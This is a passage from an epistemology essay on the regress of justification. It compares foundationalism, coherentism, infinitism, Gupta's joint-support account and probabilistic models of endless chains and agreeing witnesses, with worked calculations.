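Step 1 states a condition that must be met. Step 2 requires the person to be justified in believing that it is met, which is much more demanding. A will may be valid only if two witnesses signed it, but the heir's lack of evidence that they did doesn't make it invalid. The heir needs that evidence to *prove* that the will is valid. Similarly, a person may need a reason to believe that *F* is a good sign of truth only when they want to show that their belief is justified.

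Another problem with the move from step 1 to step 2 is that the same demand would apply to each further belief. Howard-Snyder concludes that nobody would then be justified in believing anything.

BonJour wasn't simply confusing the two requirements. The belief of Norman, the reliable clairvoyant, seems unjustified because Norman has no reason, from his own point of view, to hold it. Michael Bergmann, a critic of this approach, argues that requiring people to have justified beliefs about the grounds of their beliefs starts a regress, while dropping the requirement gives up the assurance that made the approach attractive.

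A foundationalist can take a middle position, requiring that the ground be something in the person's experience without also requiring a belief about that ground. The person looking at the wall has such a ground, but Norman doesn't. This position avoids BonJour's regress but leaves open a narrower question, which Hasan presses: why should a mere appearance justify a belief if a mere belief can't, given that either could easily be false?

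### Support that needs a partner

Anil Gupta holds that an appearance alone doesn't justify any belief about the world. He starts from the observation that different situations can produce the same experience. A review of his 2006 book *Empiricism and Experience* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews gives the example of a light green wall, which looks the same as a white wall with a green light shining on it.

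Sellars argued in *Does Empirical Knowledge Have a Foundation?* that a person can recognise that something looks green only if they have the concept of *being* green, which may involve knowing in what circumstances to look at a thing to find out its colour. Foundationalists can accept this and Sosa's similar point because both concern what a person needs in order to have the belief at all, whereas Gupta's claim is about justification itself.

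Berker (2011), in *Gupta's Gambit*, sets out the theory in detail. A person's *view* consists of all their concepts, conceptions and beliefs. Foundationalists of the usual kind say that an experience *e* entitles a person to believe certain claims, whatever else they believe. On Gupta's account, the claims depend on the view as well:

If a person has experience *e* and is entitled to hold view *v*, they are entitled to believe the claims in Γ<sub>*e*</sub>(*v*).

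Here Γ<sub>*e*</sub>(*v*) stands for the set of claims that *e* supports for someone with view *v*. Suppose a man's tie looks green. Someone with an ordinary view is entitled to believe the tie is green. Someone entitled to believe that their epilepsy medicine has tinged their eyes yellow, so that blue things look green, is entitled to believe the tie is blue. Berker stresses that the person must be *entitled* to the view. If merely holding the view were enough, a person who came to believe for silly reasons that nothing exists outside their own mind would be entitled to interpret every experience accordingly.

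The red wall example shows how this differs from ordinary foundationalism. Let *e* be the experience of a wall that looks red, *n* the belief that the lighting is normal, and *r* the belief that the wall is red.

- Together, *e* and *n* support *r*.
- *n* without *e* gives no information about the colour of the wall.
- If the person justifiably believes that a red lamp is shining on the wall, *e* doesn't support *r*, because a white wall would look the same.
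- If the person has no view about the lighting, Pryor's dogmatism implies that *e* still supports *r*, and the joint account implies that it does not.

The two accounts differ only in the last case. Both treat *e* as needing no support, but on the joint account the regress continues through *n*. The person could check *n* by holding up a sheet of paper and seeing that it looks white, but this further experience supports *n* only with the help of the belief that the paper *is* white.

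Under the rule from the earlier worked example, if every experience needs a partner belief, no belief can enter the smallest set first, so that set is empty however many experiences the person has. A foundationalist who accepts only joint support and no other source of basic beliefs therefore ends up agreeing with the sceptic.

Marushak (2021), in *On The Hypothetical Given*, reaches a similar conclusion, arguing that, given a natural assumption about support, Gupta's account leads either to scepticism or to rationalism, the view that reason provides some justification independently of experience. He considers combining the account with holism or with hinges to avoid this result, but he thinks neither is a simple fix. Gupta has replied that even if both of Marushak's arguments are sound, the resulting commitments are light and harmless.

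The joint account is therefore compatible with almost every theory in the classification. Which one it leads to depends on what supports *n*:

| What supports the belief that the lighting is normal? | Resulting theory |
|---|---|
| Reason alone, or some other source that needs no partner | Foundationalism |
| Beliefs that *r* and others like it help to support | Coherentism that admits experiences, or foundherentism if it requires them |
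| Further beliefs and experiences, without end | Impure infinitism |
| Nothing, but the person may trust it | Quietism |
| Nothing, and the person needs a reason for it | Scepticism |

It also shows that the notion of a basic justifier combines two features, needing no support and being enough without help from a belief, and that an experience may have only the first. In the earlier table, the joint account gets a "no" under "Is basic support alone enough?", at least for beliefs about the world. The middle column needs more care, because *r* has both basic and inferred support but is justified only if *n* is. Berker, who uses the idea to let experiences into coherent sets, doubts that any real beliefs and experiences fit his own tidy pattern, the entwined sextet.

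### Gupta's way out of the circle

Gupta accepts that views and perceptual beliefs depend on each other for justification. His solution to this circle borrows from a theory of circular definitions that he had earlier developed with the logician Nuel Belnap. A person starts with some view and revises it in light of each new experience. People who start with different views may end up agreeing.

Suppose that Ann believes the lighting is normal and Ben believes that a red lamp is on. Both see the wall look red. Ann concludes that it is red, while Ben draws no conclusion. Then they hold up a sheet of paper that they both believe is white, and it looks white. Ben gives up his belief about the lamp, so he now agrees with Ann that the wall is red. Gupta proposes that a person is unconditionally entitled to a belief when their experiences would lead to it from every acceptable starting view. Berker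 writes ρ<sub>*E*</sub>(*v*) for the view that results from revising *v* in light of a series of experiences *E*. The person is then entitled to believe whatever belongs to ρ<sub>*E*</sub>(*v*) for every acceptable *v*.

The restriction to "acceptable" starting views matters because someone who starts out believing that only their own mind exists can fit any experience into that view, and so will never agree with Ann. Gupta excludes such views because they are *rigid*, meaning that no series of experiences could change their basic picture of the world. He excludes the view that a demon is deceiving us for the same reason.

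This is an ingenious answer to the sceptic, but Berker finds a serious gap in its step from conditional to unconditional entitlement. Each experience entitles a person to new beliefs only if they are already entitled to their view. If Ann and Ben aren't entitled to the views they start from, it isn't clear why their later agreement would entitle them to anything. Gupta could say that people are entitled to begin with any view that isn't rigid, but that comes close to quietism.

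Berker also doubts that the theory makes experience the main authority, as Gupta wants it to, because reason has to determine which views are acceptable, what each experience supports for a given view, and how a person should revise a view. *Must empiricism be reformed?* (2025) argues that Gupta's theory lacks a good motivation on either of two readings.

Gupta has developed the account since 2006. According to *Discussion of Anil Gupta's "Outline of an Account of Experience"* (Byrne, Goldhaber and colleagues, 2020), he now holds that experience serves to "render rational certain transitions", not to give beliefs a justified status. For example, seeing the wall makes it rational to move from a view to the belief that the wall is red.

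Gupta (2023), in *Foundationalism and empirical reason*, goes further and calls his position a kind of foundationalism. Foundationalists have traditionally said that the basic claims are reports of observation and that perception warrants them. Gupta rejects this account and a variant that Sellars offered. He keeps the distinction between basic and derivative claims, but bases it on a difference between two kinds of reasoning, derivational and dialectical. A claim can then be a starting point for derivations without getting its warrant directly from perception. For example, "The wall is red" could be a starting point even though the person's view helps to make it rational.

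*The Epistemological Foundations of Scientific Observation* uses Gupta's theory to describe science in a similar way. It argues that observation depends on what the observer already thinks but still has authority, because nobody could rationally maintain a judgment that contradicts an observation report.

### Easy knowledge

Stewart Cohen's example of a table, which Hasan retells, is a problem for anyone who thinks that a red look is enough. A person sees a table that looks red, and has no reason to suspect anything unusual. They reason as follows:

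1. The table is red.
2. If it is red, it is not a white table with red lights shining on it.
3. So it is not a white table with red lights shining on it.

Dogmatists say that when a table looks red to someone, the look justifies the belief that it is red. A red table is obviously not a white table under red lights, so the person seems to be justified in ruling out that possibility without checking the lights. Cohen and many others find this far too easy, because a white table under red lights would have looked exactly the same. Reliabilists face the same problem if the person's eyesight is reliable.

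A calculation supports them. Suppose that the table is equally likely to be red or white, and that, whatever its colour, there is a 2 per cent chance that red lights are on. Before the person looks, the chance of a white table under red lights is 1 per cent. The chance that the table will look red is 51 per cent, which is 50 for a red table plus 1 for a white table under red lights. Once it looks red, the chance that it is red rises from 50 per cent to 50 in 51, or about 98 per cent. But the chance that it is white under red lights also rises, from 1 per cent to 1 in 51, or about 2 per cent. So the look can't justify the person in ruling out a white table under red lights, since it makes that slightly more likely.

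The example also shows that the look makes it probable that the table is red only because a trick was already improbable. This fits the joint account well. If *r* already depends on *n*, inferring from *r* that there are no red lights gives the person nothing new.

Dogmatists can reply that someone who has never thought about red lights doesn't assign them any probability, so the calculation doesn't describe that person. Many people are in this position, but that doesn't explain why the table's looking red should count against a possibility that predicts it. Dogmatists can also accept that the person is justified in believing that the table is red, but deny that the inference provides any new justification for ruling out the lights. This reply works only if justification doesn't always pass through a valid inference. Reliabilists can accept Cohen's result, since a person who reasons in this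 way will usually be right, but they then have to explain why the reasoning looks like such a poor way to check for red lights.

I think the dogmatist's best reply is to grant that people need some justification for thinking that the lighting is normal, but deny that this justification has to come from a belief or from evidence. Perhaps everyone has it by default. The belief that the table is red could then still be basic, in the sense that it doesn't rest on other beliefs.

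A related problem arises when a belief affects an experience. Suppose someone believes, with good reason, that their car is in the garage, and because they expect it there, they seem to see it at a quick glance. Dogmatism implies that they are now better justified than before, although the belief seems to have been counted twice. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Chris Tucker replies by comparing the case with hearing about free pizza from Bill and then from Jill. Jill's report adds support for someone who doesn't know that she heard it from Bill. This fairly describes the hearer's perspective, but Jill's report adds no real evidence, so the reply will persuade only those who think that justification depends on how things seem.

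### What would settle the dispute

At least some beliefs about present experience, such as the belief that one has a headache, seem to need no support from other beliefs, which settles part of the question. The dispute is about beliefs such as that the wall is red, which any foundationalist account of what people know about the world mostly relies on.

A small child who has never thought about lighting seems justified in believing that a wall is red, which counts against requiring a belief about the lighting for justification. But Cohen's table suggests that an object's looking red is not enough to justify believing that it is red. Both verdicts can be right if the child has justification for thinking that the lighting is normal without having any belief about it.

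The decisive question is whether a person can have that kind of justification before they have any evidence from experience. If they can, dogmatists and defenders of joint support can agree about both the child and the table, and the regress ends. If they can't, a dogmatist has to accept easy knowledge, and a defender of joint support has to find the justification in a web of beliefs, an endless series of reasons or mere trust, or concede that it is missing.

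## Can inference create justification or only pass it on?

If experience cannot justify a belief without help from other beliefs, justification may have to come from the way beliefs support one another. Many foundationalists think this is impossible because inference can only pass on justification that some belief already has. If they are right, neither a web of beliefs nor an endless chain can justify anything by itself, and every "yes" in the last column of the earlier table is wrong.

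### The conditional justification argument

When the man outside the bank infers that it is closed, his belief is justified if he is justified in believing that today is Sunday and that banks close on Sundays. His belief that it is Sunday is justified if he is justified in trusting his phone. Each inference replaces one condition with another. Hasan finds versions of this argument against infinitism in Jonathan Dancy, Fumerton and Ginet. In an endless series, every belief is justified only on the condition that the next one is, and critics say that this is no justification. They compare it with instrumental value. Money is good for what it buys, but if everything were good only as a means to something else, nothing would be good. The same objection applies to a loop of beliefs, because going around it never removes the condition.

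Klein traces the argument to two principles: the *Non-Originating Principle*, that reasoning alone cannot produce warrant, and the *Inheritance Principle*, that reasoning can pass on warrant from other beliefs. He points out that together they imply foundationalism, so an infinitist has no reason to grant both.

The argument also has a gap. In the earlier worked example, each belief in the endless chain was justified if the next one was. That condition holds if all of the beliefs are justified, and also if none is. To conclude that none is, the critic needs the further claim that justification has to start somewhere and spread. But the gap does not show that infinitism is right, because the condition gives no reason to think that all the beliefs are justified either.

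### Justification from the whole structure

Klein and the holistic coherentists say that justification belongs to the whole structure of beliefs and is not passed from one belief to another. Similarly, two notes can be in harmony although neither is harmonious by itself, and neither has to get its harmony from the other. An endless series or a coherent system justifies its members all at once, so no belief needs another to be justified first.

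Klein also gives a different account, on which warrant comes from the act of finding and citing a reason. He therefore allows even a groundless belief, like the one about alien abductions, to give some justification to what a person infers from it. When an anonymous reviewer suggested that this warrant would come from nothing, Klein replied that it came from "the process of locating and citing the reason". But it is not clear why citing a groundless belief should make a conclusion any more reasonable. The appeal to the whole structure is more plausible because it does not give this power to every reason, however bad.

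Hasan thinks that the structural answer misses the main problem even if justification does arise from the whole series. A person who has one arbitrary belief gains no justification by adding a second that entails it, and Hasan sees no reason why adding infinitely many should help. Someone who doubts a conclusion will not be satisfied by more and more valid arguments for it if nobody has shown that any of their premises are true. Hasan makes the same objection to coherentism.

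An infinitist could reply that this requires too close a connection with truth. The victim of a deceiving demon seems to have justified beliefs although most of them are false, so perhaps a justified belief only has to be likely to be true from the person's own point of view. Hasan answers that the infinitist would then have to add beliefs about the reliability of one's beliefs. Small children don't have such beliefs, and adding them only makes the set of beliefs larger. An infinitist could instead require that the reasons tend to be true. Hasan thinks that nothing in infinitism explains this requirement, and that it makes the theory a mixed one, because justification would then depend partly on something other than reasons.

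His rejoinder is right about beliefs that a person makes up. But in ordinary life, extra claims that fit together often bring people closer to the truth, as when two strangers separately tell the same story. Whether they do depends on how the claims relate to the facts and to one another, and we can state this dependence exactly using probability.

### An endless chain with a definite probability

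Atkinson and Peijnenburg describe a colony of bacteria whose line of ancestors has no beginning. Each bacterium has a single mother, and a mutant's daughter is more likely to be a mutant than a normal mother's daughter. The claim that a particular bacterium is a mutant therefore gets support from the claim that its mother was one, which gets support from the same claim about its grandmother, and so on without end.

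Suppose that a daughter has a 0.9 chance of being a mutant if her mother was one and a 0.2 chance if she was not. Let *p*<sub>0</sub> be the probability that the bacterium is a mutant, *p*<sub>1</sub> the probability that its mother was, and so on. Then

*p*<sub>0</sub> = 0.9*p*<sub>1</sub> + 0.2(1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>) = 0.2 + 0.7*p*<sub>1</sub>.

The same equation holds one generation back, so *p*<sub>1</sub> = 0.2 + 0.7*p*<sub>2</sub>. Substituting this gives *p*<sub>0</sub> = 0.34 + 0.49*p*<sub>2</sub>. After *n* steps,

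*p*<sub>0</sub> = 0.2(1 + 0.7 + 0.7<sup>2</sup> + … + 0.7<sup>*n*−1</sup>) + 0.7<sup>*n*</sup>*p*<sub>*n*</sub>.

As *n* grows, the sum in brackets approaches 1/(1 − 0.7), so the first part approaches 0.2/0.3, or 2/3. The last part is the far end's whole contribution to the chain, and it shrinks towards zero whatever *p*<sub>*n*</sub> is. After ten links, 0.7<sup>10</sup> is about 0.028. The table gives *p*<sub>0</sub> when the claim at the far end is certainly false and when it is certainly true.

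| Links to the far end | *p*<sub>0</sub> if the far claim is false | *p*<sub>0</sub> if the far claim is true |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.34 | 0.83 |
| 5 | 0.55 | 0.72 |
| 10 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| 20 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

A chain of reasons with no starting point can fix a definite probability for the claim at its near end. This also helps with the finite mind objection, since a person who stops after ten links knows that the rest of the chain can change that probability by less than 0.03. The chain also cannot make both a claim and its denial probable, because if the claim has probability 2/3, its denial has probability 1/3.

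The result fits less well with Fantl's idea that a longer series of reasons gives more justification. If the ancestor at the far end was a mutant, lengthening the chain from one link to ten lowers the probability from 0.90 to 0.68. Atkinson and Peijnenburg suggest that accuracy grows with the chain, since each link brings the probability closer to its final value, which may be higher or lower.

The far end loses its influence more slowly when the links are tighter. *A Note Concerning Infinite Regresses of Deferred Justification* uses 0.99 and 0.02 in place of 0.9 and 0.2. The final probability is again 2/3, but each link now multiplies the influence of the far end by 0.97, so it takes more than a hundred links to bring it below 3 per cent. If the numbers were 1 and 0, so that each claim was true exactly when the next one was, the far end would never lose its influence, and the chain would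 give *p*<sub>0</sub> no definite value. The traditional objection is correct about such chains.

If a normal mother could never have a mutant daughter, the 0.2 would be 0 and *p*<sub>0</sub> would equal 0.9<sup>*n*</sup>*p*<sub>*n*</sub>, which approaches 0 as *n* grows. The 2/3 therefore depends on the chance that a claim in the chain is true even when the next one is false. Atkinson and Peijnenburg compare this to people passing buckets along an endless line to put out a fire. If everyone can get water only from the next person, it is hard to see how any water reaches the fire. But rain may fill a bucket somewhere along the line, so water can reach the fire without anyone standing beside a lake.

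### Whether the conditional probabilities are basic

If the conditional probabilities 0.9 and 0.2 supply the justification, they may be basic justifiers of an unfamiliar kind. Atkinson and Peijnenburg say that scientists get such numbers from observation and experiment, for instance by counting mutants among the daughters of mutants. They use this to distinguish the bacteria from a fairy tale with the same structure, in which mothers pass on a magical power to turn princes into frogs. But they resist the conclusion that the numbers are basic beliefs in the traditional sense. A conditional probability is only the probability of one thing if another is the case. People can also question any of these numbers, and perhaps support it with a further chain.

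*A Note Concerning Infinite Regresses of Deferred Justification* objects that the endless chain doesn't justify the conclusion. Someone who is justified in believing that 0.9 and 0.2 hold for every generation can deduce the 2/3 in a few lines, as above. That argument is finite, and a foundationalist can accept it, since the belief about the numbers may rest on basic beliefs. For the case to support infinitism, the person would have to believe that the bacterium is a mutant because its mother was, that its mother was because its grandmother was, and so on. But then every step relies on a claim that still needs support, and the conditional justification argument applies as before.

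The person might instead reason about probabilities at every step, each time leaving the claim that the remaining formula equals 2/3 to the next step. This claim becomes less and less risky, because the far end of the chain matters less and less. But if it ever became safe enough to accept, the finite series of steps up to that point would be enough without the rest of the chain.

*Infinite Epistemic Regress and Internalism* likewise argues that Peijnenburg and Atkinson do not address the traditional regress problem, and Podlaskowski and Smith (2014), in *Probabilistic regresses and the availability problem for infinitism*, urge caution about how the mathematics helps infinitists. These critics seem right. The calculation starts from infinitely many probabilities and derives one more. If the starting probabilities need no support, they are basic justifiers, even though they lie along the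 chain and not at its end. If they do need support, the regress starts again at every link. Atkinson and Peijnenburg have established that a chain can be connected with the world without a foundation at its far end. This suits an impure infinitist such as Aikin, who wants both an endless chain and direct support along the way.

Herzberg (2014), in *The dialectics of infinitism and coherentism*, proves that the principle that inference passes justification from one belief to the next has unwelcome consequences when it is applied repeatedly to merely probable steps. The consequences resemble the ancient paradox in which removing one grain at a time never seems to destroy a heap. He recommends giving up strong forms of both foundationalism and infinitism, and assessing an endless series of beliefs by how coherent it is. It therefore matters whether coherence can raise probability.

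### Agreeing witnesses

C. I. Lewis called a set of claims *congruent* when each is more probable given the others than it is alone. In his example, several unreliable witnesses who have not consulted one another tell the same story. Van Cleve's *Why Coherence Is not Enough* gives the example of a person who seems to remember seeing a skunk last night, seems to remember smelling one, remembers that the lid was on the dustbin at bedtime, and now sees rubbish strewn about.

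Suppose that a claim has a probability of 0.1 before anyone says anything. Each witness will report that it is true with probability 0.8 if it is true and 0.2 if it is false. The reports are independent given the truth or falsity of the claim, which means that once we know whether it is true, one witness's report tells us nothing more about what the other will say. After one report, the probability is

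(0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 0.08/0.26 ≈ 0.31.

After two, it is

(0.1 × 0.8<sup>2</sup>) / (0.1 × 0.8<sup>2</sup> + 0.9 × 0.2<sup>2</sup>) = 0.064/0.1 = 0.64.

A third report raises it to about 0.88. No single witness makes the claim more likely than not, but two of them together do.

If each witness is instead equally likely to make the report whether or not the claim is true, say with probability 0.5, two reports give a probability of (0.1 × 0.25)/(0.1 × 0.25 + 0.9 × 0.25), which is 0.1. A thousand such witnesses would also leave it at 0.1. Lewis concluded that congruence can increase the credibility of a set of claims only if some of them already have credibility. Van Cleve agrees, saying that coherence amplifies warrant but does not create it. The calculation also answers BonJour's question of why coherence cannot produce justification if it can strengthen it. Each report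 multiplies the odds in favour of the claim by some number, and if that number is 1, further reports leave the odds unchanged.

Lewis thought a memory had to be more likely true than false before other memories could strengthen it. BonJour thought no initial credibility was needed, and that even habitual liars would be believable if enough of them independently told the same story. Van Cleve compares the two views using a formula from George Boole, which seems to favour Lewis. When two witnesses who are each right 60 per cent of the time agree, they are right 69 per cent of the time, but if each is right only 10 per cent of the time, that falls to about 1 per cent.

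But Boole's formula assumes a question with only two possible answers. Michael Huemer devised one for questions with any number of answers. If there are *n* possible answers and each witness is right with probability *p*, the probability that an answer they agree on is correct is

(*n* − 1)*p*<sup>2</sup> / ((*n* − 1)*p*<sup>2</sup> + (1 − *p*)<sup>2</sup>).

Suppose two people glimpse a number plate and each has a 30 per cent chance of getting its last digit right. If they name the same digit, there is a 62 per cent chance that it is correct. With a hundred possible answers the formula gives about 95 per cent (van Cleve prints 86, apparently a slip). Agreement adds support when each witness does better than guessing, that is, when each is right more than one time in *n*. Lewis therefore asked for too much. The earlier calculation also illustrates this, since one report raised the claim's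 probability from 0.1 to 0.31, even though that is still well below a half. BonJour asked for too little, because under these assumptions agreement between witnesses who do no better than chance adds no support.

Van Cleve points out that the calculations assume the witnesses really made their reports. If the courtroom existed only in a dream or a novel, the agreement of the testimony would count for little. Similarly, a person relying on their own memories must know that they seem to remember these things. Van Cleve thinks this knowledge must be basic, with high credibility of its own, unless merely having the memories counts in favour of what they represent, whether or not the person knows about them. Either way, something other than coherence contributes to justification. BonJour's Observation Requirement ran into the same difficulty.

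### The impossibility results

Witnesses who tell an identical story are an extreme case. Coherentists want to show more generally that the more coherent a set of beliefs is, the more likely it is to be true. In 1994 Klein and Ted Warfield pointed out a problem. Suppose a detective has good evidence that a suspect committed a crime and good evidence that he was two hundred miles away at the time. Adding the belief that the suspect has an identical twin makes the detective's beliefs more coherent. But it can't make them more likely to all be true, because a set of claims is never more likely to be entirely true than a smaller set it contains.

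Defenders of coherence answered that the comparison has to keep other things equal and must take into account the evidence for each belief. Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann, in *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003), showed that this is not enough. Their assumptions are generous to the coherentist. Each claim has its own witness, the reports are independent, and every witness is equally reliable and better than chance. The sets being compared also start with the same probability of being true throughout. Their method can be applied to two sets of three claims with these starting probabilities:

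| | All three true | Exactly one false | Exactly two false | All false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set A | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Set B | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |

Let *x* be the probability that a witness reports a false claim divided by the probability that the witness reports a true one. Once there is a report for every claim, the probability that all three are true is 0.1 divided by

0.1 + (one false)*x* + (two false)*x*<sup>2</sup> + (all false)*x*<sup>3</sup>,

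where the words in brackets stand for the probabilities in the table. With good witnesses, who report a truth with probability 0.9 and a falsehood with probability 0.1, set A comes out at 81 per cent and set B at 90. With poor witnesses, for whom the figures are 0.6 and 0.4, set A comes out at 23 per cent and set B at 20.

Coherence is supposed to depend only on how the claims in a set are related, and those relations are the same whoever the witnesses are. So a measure of coherence must rank set A above set B, rank B above A, or rank them equal. Whichever ranking it gives will be a bad guide to truth for one kind of witness. Bovens and Hartmann concluded that the coherence of some sets cannot be compared.

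Erik Olsson reached a similar result in *Against Coherence* (2005), using a model in which two witnesses say exactly the same thing. Each either knows the truth or is guessing, and nobody can tell which. A witness who is guessing makes a given report as often as its initial probability would suggest. If each witness has an even chance of knowing, two reports raise a claim's probability from 0.01 to about 0.99, or from 0.9 to about 0.98. If the chance that each witness knows is only one in ten, the first claim rises to about 0.60 and the second to about 0.92. The unlikely claim ends up more probable than the likely one when the witnesses have a good chance of knowing, because they would rarely agree on it by luck. So again, no measure based only on the claims ranks them correctly in every case.

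Coherence can still be evidence of truth, as it is in the first witness calculation. But these theorems undermine the hope that a single coherence score could measure how well justified a person's beliefs are, since the reliability of the sources matters separately and can reverse the ranking.

### Huemer's weak coherentism

In *Weak Bayesian Coherentism* (2007), Huemer argued that coherentists can reject the assumptions behind these results, particularly the assumption that the reports are independent given the truth. He derived a condition under which agreement between two sources can raise the probability of what they report even though neither source has any credibility alone.

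A small example makes this less surprising. A question has ten equally likely answers. There is a 10 per cent chance that the two witnesses both know the right one. Otherwise, each picks one of the nine wrong answers separately and at random. A single witness is right one time in ten, which is no better than chance, so one report leaves the probability of the reported answer at 0.1. The witnesses agree on the right answer with probability 0.1 and on the same wrong answer with probability 0.9 × 1/9, which is also 0.1. So if they agree, there is an even chance that they are right.

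The reports are not independent here, because learning that one witness is right would show that the other is too. Their agreement is evidence about what kind of witnesses they are, and it is evidence about the answer only because of that. This is close to what BonJour meant when he said that truth-telling would become the only available explanation of the liars' agreement. The slogan that coherence only amplifies is therefore too simple, since neither report had any credibility to amplify.

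Still, the increase depends not only on the agreement but also on assuming that the two witnesses are probably alike and that, when wrong, they choose their answers separately. If they had settled on a wrong answer together beforehand, they would always agree, and their agreement would leave the probability at 0.1. A critic will ask what justifies these assumptions. A coherentist can say that they too are justified by fitting in with the person's other beliefs, but the calculation cannot support this answer, because every such calculation has to start from some probabilities.

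### Whether justification has to promote truth

If Berker is right that justification does not have to promote truth, all these results are irrelevant. He thinks the demand that it do so rests on a consequentialist view, on which a belief is justified by how well holding it, or following the rule that allows it, promotes a good balance of true beliefs over false ones. Berker compares BonJour, who valued coherence as a means to truth, with a utilitarian who is not a Kantian but tells people to follow Kant's moral principles because doing so produces the most happiness.

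We have a good reason to reject the consequentialist picture. A scientist might be able to get a large grant only by sincerely believing something that all the evidence is against. The grant would pay for research that gave her thousands of true beliefs and corrected many false ones. Holding the belief would improve her overall balance of true to false beliefs, but the belief would plainly not be justified.

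This does not fully answer Hasan's objection, though. He wants some reason to think that the particular belief is true, and the scientist's belief seems unjustified precisely because she has no such reason. A person can refuse to accept one false belief for the sake of many true ones and still require that whatever justifies a belief make it likely to be true. Berker's reply therefore works best against theorists who, like Alston, explain justification through the aim of having a large body of mostly true beliefs. Berker also points out that foundationalist and infinitist theories can reject consequentialism, so rejecting it does not favour coherentism over its rivals.

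## Do the five theories stay distinct?

Foundationalists say that some beliefs are basic, and coherentists and infinitists say that none are. But philosophers use "basic" in more than one sense, and some theories allow basic beliefs in one sense but not in another.

### Three senses of "basic"

Hasan distinguishes three senses, which we can name after what a basic belief does without:

- A belief is *belief-independent* if its justification does not depend on any other belief.
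- It is *status-independent* if its justification does not depend on any other belief being justified.
- It is *inference-independent* if its justification does not depend on inferential relations to other beliefs.

Suppose Mia believes that it is raining, and also believes that she believes this. Some philosophers think that the justification of her belief about her own mind depends on her belief about the rain. But even if her belief about the rain is unjustified because she only guessed, she is justified in thinking that she has it, and she doesn't infer this from anything. Her belief about her own mind is therefore status-independent and inference-independent, but not belief-independent.

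Suppose Mia saw this morning that the garage door was open, and remembers it this evening. Some reliabilists would say that her memory preserves whatever justification she had in the morning. If she had only guessed that the door was open, remembering the guess would not make it justified. Her evening belief depends on her morning belief and on whether that belief was justified, but she doesn't infer it, so it is only inference-independent.

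| Belief | Belief-independent? | Status-independent? | Inference-independent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I have a headache" | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "I believe that it is raining" | No | Yes | Yes |
| "The garage door was open", remembered | No | No | Yes |
| Any belief in a coherent system, according to a holistic coherentist | No | Yes | No |
| "The bank is closed", inferred from the day and the banking hours | No | No | No |

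The regress argument starts from the claim that every justified belief is either basic or justified by inference. Mia's belief about her own mind is neither if "basic" means belief-independent, and her remembered belief is neither if it means status-independent. If "basic" means inference-independent, the claim holds for these cases, but then a line of inferences can end at a remembered belief whose justification comes from further back.

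The answers in the first column of the earlier table, on whether basic support alone is enough, also depend on the sense of "basic". Foundationalists can answer "yes" in all three senses, because of beliefs like the one about the headache. Foundherentists keep their qualified "no", since they think that beliefs about the world normally need support from other beliefs that are themselves justified to some degree. But if "basic" means status-independent, holistic coherentists must answer "yes", because they deny that justification passes between beliefs. So must Klein when he says that justification belongs to a whole endless series of reasons.

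Hasan suggests treating every relation that makes beliefs coherent as inferential in a broad sense. Coherentists and infinitists then say that every justified belief depends on such relations, while foundationalists say that some do not. This restores the usual division, but Hasan concludes that no single definition of "basic" captures the whole debate.

The child who believes that a wall is red has no belief about the lighting. So if everyone has default justification for thinking that the lighting is normal, the child's belief about the wall can be belief-independent. Whether it is also status-independent depends on whether we count justification for claims that a person has never considered.

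### One-step foundationalism

Holistic coherentists say a belief is justified because it belongs to a coherent system. A system's coherence is not a belief, so nothing has to justify it, and the explanation stops after one step. A foundationalist's explanation of the belief about the headache stops in the same way. Klein therefore called holistic coherentism "one-step foundationalism", and Plantinga called coherentism "a special case (a very special case) of foundationalism".

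The charge applies to Klein's own theory too. If a belief is justified because an endless series of reasons supports it, and justification belongs to the series as a whole, this explanation also stops after one step. A critic can therefore ask Klein, as he asks coherentists, why beliefs with this feature should be likely to be true.

Howard-Snyder thinks the charge shows that the definition of a basic belief is too loose. If a basic belief is one that owes its justification to something other than the person's other beliefs, every belief in a coherent system is basic, because coherence is not a belief. He therefore adds that the justification must not come from the coherence of the person's beliefs either. He revises the definition again to allow for foundationalists who think a basic belief can be justified without owing its justification to anything. In the final version, a basic belief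 is a justified belief that does not owe its justification wholly to other beliefs, to coherence or to a combination of the two.

This definition excludes coherentism by name, so it doesn't explain how coherence differs from a headache. It also doesn't clearly exclude Klein's theory. The reasons in his endless series only have to be available, and the person has never believed most of them. The series is therefore neither a set of the person's other beliefs nor the coherence of those beliefs. Howard-Snyder would need to exclude endless series by name as well, or find something they share with coherence.

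Berker calls the charge only half correct. It fits holistic coherentism as an account of where justification comes from, though he finds even this slightly unfair, because the regress of justification assumes that beliefs pass justification to one another, which holists deny. It doesn't fit the regress of support, which for a holist runs in circles. Klein can give the same reply, because he holds that the regress of support never ends. Sorting the theories by their patterns of support therefore keeps them distinct, although holistic theories and foundationalism explain where justification comes from in similar ways.

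### Sosa's deeper foundationalism

In *The Raft and the Pyramid*, Sosa argues that foundationalists and coherentists share the aim of identifying the facts that make a belief justified. If a car is good because it is economical and rarely breaks down, an exact copy of it must be just as good. Likewise, if a belief is justified because of its content and its basis in perception, memory or inference, any belief exactly like it in these respects must be equally well justified. Philosophers say that justification *supervenes* on other facts, meaning that two beliefs can't differ in justification without also differing in those facts.

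Many theorists want more than this. They want general principles that state which facts make a belief justified, and ideally a simple theory made up of such principles. Sosa calls this project *formal foundationalism*, and illustrates it with a crude theory of what is good:

1. Every pleasure is good.
2. Whatever causes something good is good.
3. Nothing else is good.

Traditional foundationalism has the same form. It says that every infallible and indubitable belief is justified, that whatever a person deduces from justified beliefs is justified, and that nothing else is. Coherentism can be simpler still. It says that a belief is justified if and only if it belongs to a coherent and comprehensive system. If coherentists can define coherence without using words like "reasonable", perhaps in terms of logic, probability and explanation, then both theories explain justification by facts that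 are not themselves about justification.

This agreement does not settle the dispute about the regress. Even a sceptic could accept a foundationalist's principles and add that no belief satisfies them. The agreement does conflict with linear infinitism, which holds that each belief is justified only because the next one is, so its explanation of justification never reaches a fact that is not about justification. A linear infinitist could reply that the endless series as a whole determines which beliefs are justified, but this is close to Klein's holistic view.

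Sosa uses the same idea to answer arguments like BonJour's early one against basic beliefs. If every justified belief needed a further justified belief about it, no collection of other facts could be enough to justify a belief. Sosa adds that two beliefs may be justified together without either depending on the other. A person who is justified in believing that they are in pain is also justified in believing that someone is in pain, but they don't need the general belief to be justified in the particular one.

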